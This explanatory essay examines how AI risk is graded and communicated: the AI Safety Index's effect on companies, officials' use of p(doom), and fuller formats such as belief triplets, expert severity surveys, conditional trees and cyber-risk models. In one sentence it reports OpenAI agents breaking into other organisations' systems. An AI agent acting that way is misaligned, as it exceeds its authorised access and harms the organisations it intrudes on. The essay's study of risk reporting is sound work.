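The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools every year. Data from 1996 to 2003 show that a school's rank affected where students applied and whom schools admitted. A school that fell in the ranking by chance could attract weaker applicants, which would lower its rank again the next year. A random difference between two schools could therefore become a real one.

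The sociologists Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland explain in *The discipline of rankings* (2009) why law schools couldn't shield themselves from the pressure of rankings. A ranking keeps a school under constant observation and sets a standard for what a normal school looks like. Sauder and Espeland argue that rankings work by seduction as well as coercion, and that they changed how people saw legal education.

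It also changed what schools reported. *U.S. News* counted the share of graduates with jobs, and for years a job in a beauty salon could count the same as one in a law firm. The magazine and the American Bar Association then tightened the rules. In an interview about his and Espeland's book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), Sauder said the changes hadn't discouraged law schools, which found a way to game each improved measure.

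Schools found it hard to leave the rankings. In November 2022 the law schools at Yale and Harvard, which had always ranked near the top, said they would stop giving U.S. News & World Report their data, but the magazine continued to rank them using public information. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute graded xAI in 2026 although the company hadn't answered its survey.

### What AI companies did after the grades

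The AI Safety Index has had four editions, and its organisers say that companies are taking it more seriously. Survey participation is the easiest part of this claim to check. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that four of the five American companies answered for the December 2025 edition. Meta then joined and xAI dropped out, so five of eight companies answered in December and five of nine in July. The share taking part had therefore just fallen from 63% to 56% when Tegmark told Axios that more than half now do. He also said there was almost no interest at first, so the longer trend is still upward.

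As an example of a change in practice, Tegmark told Kulp that Google had become more open about its whistleblowing policy. The index may well have contributed. Sixteen of the 35 questions in the 2026 survey are about whistleblowing, and a company that has to answer them every few months has a reason to clarify its policy. But in September 2025 California passed a law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, so Google had another reason to review the policy at about the same time.

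The law is an even better explanation for changes to safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation and the use of models inside the company, and Meta with describing in more detail how it identifies risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also published fuller frameworks. The institute notes that these changes came as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

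One way to separate the two causes is to look at practices the index rewards but the law mostly doesn't require. On these, companies have changed less or moved in the wrong direction. In December 2025 every company got a D or an F for existential safety, and in July 2026 the best grade was a D+. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their promises to pause. They might have weakened them further without the index, but nobody has shown this. A grade can more plausibly get a company to answer a questionnaire or publish a document than to accept a burdensome commitment its competitors haven't made.

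Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies dropped earlier bans on military uses of their AI. The index was being published during this period, but it had no indicator for military use until the 2026 edition, so the reversal doesn't show that companies ignored a bad grade. Later editions will be a better test of whether companies respond to grades on military use.

Governments cared about *Doing Business* partly because they thought investors did. Nobody has run an experiment to see whether investors or business customers treat an AI company differently depending on its grade. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply by describing the same company with a C+, an F or no grade and comparing the responses.

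### Officials and p(doom)

Lina Khan gave her p(doom) as 15% while she chaired the Federal Trade Commission. The figure expressed her opinion but had no obvious use in her work, because the commission enforces competition and consumer protection law, and its cases don't depend on the chance of human extinction.

Other leaders have talked about extinction without giving a probability. In 2023 hundreds of AI experts signed the same "global priority" statement that Kestin and Soares later put to their Harvard audience. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in a speech that September, and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, did so in October. Sunak told people not to lose sleep over the risk, but in the same speech he announced a government institute to test AI models. The statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was apparently enough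 to justify the institute, so he didn't have to defend a probability such as 5% or 20%.

Verbal warnings can also be misunderstood. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Altman's meaning would have been harder to mistake if he had given a probability of extinction.

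More recent official warnings have used words rather than numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by many governments, found that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, according to Scribner. Experts can test that judgement because it concerns what AI can do now. At a United Nations conference in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that we may be the last generation able to set the terms on which people and machines coexist.

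Officials can also act quickly without a p(doom). In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to its flaw-finding model Mythos. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The government was reacting to something AI had already done. Private estimates of extinction risk may still have influenced which officials were paying attention, but the stated reason didn't depend on them.

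### September 2026

Hubinger's statement that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade spread widely within a day. Tom's Hardware ran the headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* and joked that this was slightly less than the New York Jets' chance of reaching the play-offs. The joke shows how easily a percentage can be repeated without conveying its seriousness, since a 10% chance that is disappointing for a football team is appalling when the outcome is human extinction.

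People used the 10% figure to support opposite conclusions. In the coverage, it appeared beside Jacob Coxon's accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and readers could take it as a reason to stop both companies. Hubinger, who supplied the figure, said Anthropic was trying its best and stayed there. Shendruk then cited it as an example of false precision. A government adviser could have quoted it to argue for restricting Anthropic, trusting Anthropic over its competitors or ignoring such estimates.

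Scribner's explainer, published the day after Hubinger's post, included the 10% alongside individual p(doom)s of up to 99.99% and a chart from a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. Experts in that survey put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5%, about 70 times the LEAP experts' 0.3% for a global catastrophe by the same year. They also put the chance of catastrophic harm from false information at 12.8%, so the survey's "catastrophic harm" is probably much milder than the death of a tenth of humanity.

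Nobody can confidently attribute what governments did about AI that autumn to Hubinger's figure, because officials could have been responding to several other events around the same time. On 1 September, a week before his post, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. Two days later, Axios published an interview in which Altman said "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Journalists were also reporting on OpenAI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, and Coxon then resigned.

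Companies' later calls for restraint have the same problem. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause, all on the condition that other companies, including Chinese ones, stopped too. These positions were public at least two months before Hubinger gave his figure, so anyone who looked only at what the companies said after September could easily give the figure too much credit.

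Researchers could look for more direct evidence, such as officials' notes, draft speeches or briefing papers that cite the 10%. They could also compare countries where coverage led with the number with countries where it led with the resignation. They would still have less to work with than Doshi and colleagues, who could compare the years before and after the World Bank began to rank every country. By contrast, Hubinger's percentage, his support for Coxon and the news of Coxon's resignation all reached the public within hours of each other.

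## Reports that give more than one number

A single figure like Hubinger's 10% doesn't show how much evidence supports it or what would change the forecaster's mind. Several groups of researchers have designed reports that include this information. These reports take more work to produce and longer to read than a p(doom), so they are worthwhile only if readers can use the extra information.

### A die with three unseen sides

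*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that probability describes chance well but ignorance badly, and that uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance. Andrew Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. His main example is a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and you don't know what is on the other three.

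Lohn uses "Belief" for the degree to which the evidence supports rolling a star. Here it is 1/6, because only one of the six sides definitely has a star. Two sides definitely have no star, which leaves four that could have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you assume the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. If you had seen every side, all three numbers would be the same.

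Lohn writes this knowledge as a triplet: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the sum of the first and third. The method was made for cases like a trial, where the jury knows more about the witnesses than about the crime. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, the jury has 80% Belief in his guilt. It has no reason to be 20% certain of his innocence, because an unreliable witness can still be right.

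Very different triplets can give the same probability. Lohn divides the certainty for an event by the total certainty for and against it, so [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both come to 25%. An expert who reports the first triplet claims to know everything relevant, while one who reports the second has almost no evidence either way, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Triplets would also distinguish Ruth from Sam, the two invented forecasters who both said 10%. Ruth, who had good evidence, might report [0.09, 0.81, 0.10], and Sam might report [0.01, 0.09, 0.90]. A government could then see that an audit was much more likely to change Sam's estimate than Ruth's.

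Lohn applies this to the adversarial collaboration, in which the sceptics started at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%, a 250-fold gap. The sceptics' triplet could have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have a Belief of 0.05%. They would agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree about the case against it, and about how much they didn't know. This is only a mathematical possibility. Judging by the arguments the groups gave, Lohn expects that their Beliefs differed, but nobody asked them the extra question that would settle it. (He also describes the 25% at one point as a probability of extinction, although the forecast was for existential catastrophe, which is broader.)

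Lohn chooses to leave out the ignorance value when converting a triplet to a probability. Someone who instead split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into almost 50% rather than 25%, and would put the chance of a star at 5 in 12 rather than 1 in 3. Inferring a triplet from a stated probability is therefore risky, and asking the expert directly is safer. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

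### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Before combining these figures, Lohn has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they represent ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8], where the zeros mean that neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe. If the experts' evidence is independent, the chance that neither has good evidence for catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68. The combined Belief is the remaining 0.32, and the Plausibility is 1.

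The remainder could instead mean certainty that no catastrophe will happen, which gives [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Agreement on catastrophe is then 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence points to catastrophe and the other's rules it out. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest to sum to 1, so Belief is 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042. Plausibility is the same, because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 0.03 and raises Plausibility to 0.32.

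An analyst might also consider both experts only 30% reliable. The analyst would then multiply their certainties by 0.3 and count the other 0.7 as ignorance.

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
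| The same, with experts 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same, with experts 30% reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| The same, with experts who share their evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Two answers of 15% and 20% can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. The ordinary pooling rules would all give a little over 17%.

Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, lower than either expert's figure, because it treats both figures as independent evidence against catastrophe. As with extremizing, whether this is right depends on where the experts started. It is right if they started at 50% and separate evidence brought each of them down. If they both started at 5%, and separate evidence raised them to 15% and 20%, the combined estimate should be about 46%.

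Dempster's rule can also go badly wrong when experts contradict each other. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and gives 1% to a brain tumour. Another is 99% certain of concussion and also gives 1% to a tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so the rule gives it a Belief of 100%. Yager's rule gives it a Belief of 0.01% and treats nearly everything else as ignorance, which seems much more sensible.

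Lohn calls the "strange and varied outcomes" of these rules an important shortcoming. He also warns that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. They could be worse, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities, or better, if it is easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of a claim. He mainly argues that the method communicates risk better. Researchers could test this on readers, but he reports no such test.

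### Dividing 100 points among five levels of harm

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, kept ordinary probabilities but asked experts for more of them. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

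The study covered 24 risks, and the experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once assuming no additional safeguards, and again assuming governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks.

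| Risk | No additional safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These experts thought safeguards would more than halve the danger from competition but reduce the danger from concentrated power by only about two-fifths. A p(doom) can't show that difference, though LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress make a similar distinction for the pace of AI. The experts also considered AI users and the public most vulnerable, and gave most responsibility for acting to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI.

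The percentages, some of which appeared in Scribner's chart, are high partly because "catastrophic" covers so much. It means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to things like democracy or privacy. The scale equates a death with $100,000, less than a twentieth of the figure implied by AIRO's thresholds. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't match well, and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. The scale also has a gap, since a $50 billion loss is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

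The safeguards were left vague on purpose, so different experts may have imagined different policies. Many of the experts volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

Readers also can't add the risks together, because the study didn't collect data on how they overlap. Without additional safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. If each of those 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same few events would cause all the catastrophes, the chance could be as low as 21.5%.

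### Trees of warning signs

A conditional tree shows what would change a forecaster's mind. It starts with a probability, branches on whether certain warning events happen, and gives a new probability at the end of each branch. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute about what would shift their estimates of extinction by AI. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

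They then measured each question's value of information, which combines how much an answer would change a person's estimate with how likely that answer is. An event that would multiply someone's estimate by 100 scores low if it is almost certain not to happen.

One of their trees combines the answers of seven superforecasters, who together put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 0.94%. The first of its two warning events is that a panel of experts concludes by 2030 that germs capable of wiping out humanity will soon be cheap and practical to make. The second is that AI causes more than a million unintended deaths by 2050, and experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. The estimate rises to 6.21% if both events happen and roughly halves if neither does. The superforecasters put the chance of both happening at 2.82%, so that branch contributes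 only about a fifth of their overall estimate (0.0282 × 6.21% = 0.18%).

Of the formats here, a tree is probably the most useful to an official who has to monitor AI, because it lists what to look for and how much each item matters. The evidence for this tree is thin, though. Questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on two forecasting sites, but users of those sites mostly choose questions that interest them, not ones that bear on extinction. Even the best question was expected to reduce the superforecasters' uncertainty by only about 6%.

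Individual respondents also had a large effect. The top-ranked question for 2030 was whether AI systems would cut many people off from their money, the vote or the internet. It scored high because of one superforecaster, whose estimate would rise from 0.1% to 10% if this happened. The group's average estimate of extinction had been 0.25% in an earlier survey, before two members raised theirs, one from 1% to 4.2%.

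### From a model's abilities to damage in dollars

A quantitative risk model starts with what an AI system can do and works forward to the harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, for attacks that range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is calculated by multiplying the chances of completing each step, such as breaking in and then taking control. Experts look at the hacking tests an AI system can pass and estimate how a system that good would change each factor.

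Here is a chain with invented numbers for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage from each success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| **Expected damage each year** | **$200 million** | **$900 million** |

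No factor rises by more than 60%, but the expected damage becomes 4.5 times as large. The model also allows a comparison of safeguards, which a "High" rating for cybersecurity does not. Keeping new groups from joining in would cut the total from $900 million to $600 million. Keeping the success rate at 5% would cut it to about $563 million, so that safeguard would be the better choice at the same price.

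In September 2026, the nonprofit SaferAI, which also rates companies' safety frameworks, published *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the weaknesses of such models. It drew on a workshop of 22 experts. Lohn and people who developed the two methods it compares helped write it, so they are partly criticizing their own work.

Most models treat their factors as independent, which is a weakness because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose AI is equally likely to raise all four factors in the table or none of them. The expected damage is then $550 million, halfway between the two totals. An analyst who averaged each factor separately and multiplied the averages would get only $457 million. Modelling the connections properly is a lot of work because the number of pairs rises from 10 with five factors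 to 45 with ten.

The models also cover only the routes to harm that someone chose to include, so Jackson and colleagues warn that many of them may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help a company choose between safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, since a model with many uncertain inputs can look more accurate than it is. Researchers can't check the totals for catastrophic harm, but they can check individual links, for example by measuring how much better novices do at hacking with an AI system than without one.

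Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one of the risk models, and language models playing the part of experts supplied the rest. The language models tended to predict less additional risk than the humans, and with more certainty. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the systems under assessment would be helping to assess themselves. They recommend building several different risk models. If the totals disagree but every model ranks the same safeguard first, a company can still act on the ranking.

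### Stories instead of forecasts

Scenario planners describe several contrasting futures and check whether a plan would work in each, often without saying how likely each future is. The mainframe maker that forecast demand for computing power but not the machines that would supply it could have used this method. Harford thinks its planners should have thrown away their graphs and "hired a science-fiction writer".

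A p(doom) of 10% is compatible with two futures that would need different policies. In one, three companies run all the strongest AI systems in their own data centres, and a ministry's plan to license AI companies might work well. In the other, anyone can download those systems, so licences would do little and the ministry would need better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

Scenarios can't be wrong, which is the fault Tetlock found in vague forecasts. A detailed story also tends to feel more likely than a sketchy one, although each added detail makes it less likely. A planner deciding how much to spend on each future still needs at least a rough probability for it.

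### Costs and room for manipulation

| Format | Work involved | What the reader gets | An easy way to slant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(doom) | A moment's thought | One percentage | Leave "doom" undefined |
| Triplet | Two extra questions | Three numbers | Quote only Belief or only Plausibility |
| Severity distribution | Three rounds with 272 experts | 240 averages (24 risks, five levels, two scenarios) | Set a low bar for "catastrophic" |
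| Conditional tree | 24 interviews and several surveys | A diagram with branches | Choose alarming or reassuring events |
| Risk model | Data and expert estimates for every factor | A range of damage and its causes | Leave out a route to harm |
| Scenarios | Writing and discussion | Several stories | Make one story more vivid |

Triplets require far less effort than the other improvements, but they are easy to misuse. An expert who knows nothing would report [0, 0, 1]. A campaigner could then call catastrophe 100% plausible, and a company could say there was 0% Belief in it. Lohn expects high ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so lead to more aggressive policy.

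Risk models give their makers more choices, and AI developers have strong commercial reasons to make the result look low. Jackson and colleagues want independent evaluators to check the models, and say an organisation that sells services to a developer shouldn't also audit it. Publishing the inputs would let critics dispute each one, as they can with Carlsmith's six steps. But details of how an attack would work may help attackers, so workshop participants favoured showing the most sensitive parts only to trusted bodies.

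None of these works tests whether people make better decisions with the fuller format. McCaslin and colleagues come closest, but they measured how far forecasters expected to change their estimates, not what anyone did. The experiments on ranges give some reason for doubt, since readers and officials made too little use of the ranges they were given. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could tell some officials that Ruth and Sam both say 10%, show others the two triplets, and see which group pays for an audit in the right case.

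### Will readers take one number anyway?

Readers reduced both Müller and Bostrom's survey and *AI 2027*'s long story to a single year. Saeri and colleagues reduced their own distributions to a single count. Their first highlight is that 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, a count that depends on both the definition of "catastrophic" and the 10% cut-off. They describe the cut-off as a reference level for comparison and say that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it.

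So a fuller report is unlikely to keep a single figure out of the headlines. It can still help the smaller number of people who make decisions, because an adviser who sees "18 of 24" can look up the definitions and the effect of safeguards, which nobody can do for most p(doom)s. A report's writers can also choose a better short version, such as "21.5% without additional safeguards, 12% with them", which fits in a headline and shows that the experts think the outcome depends on what people do.
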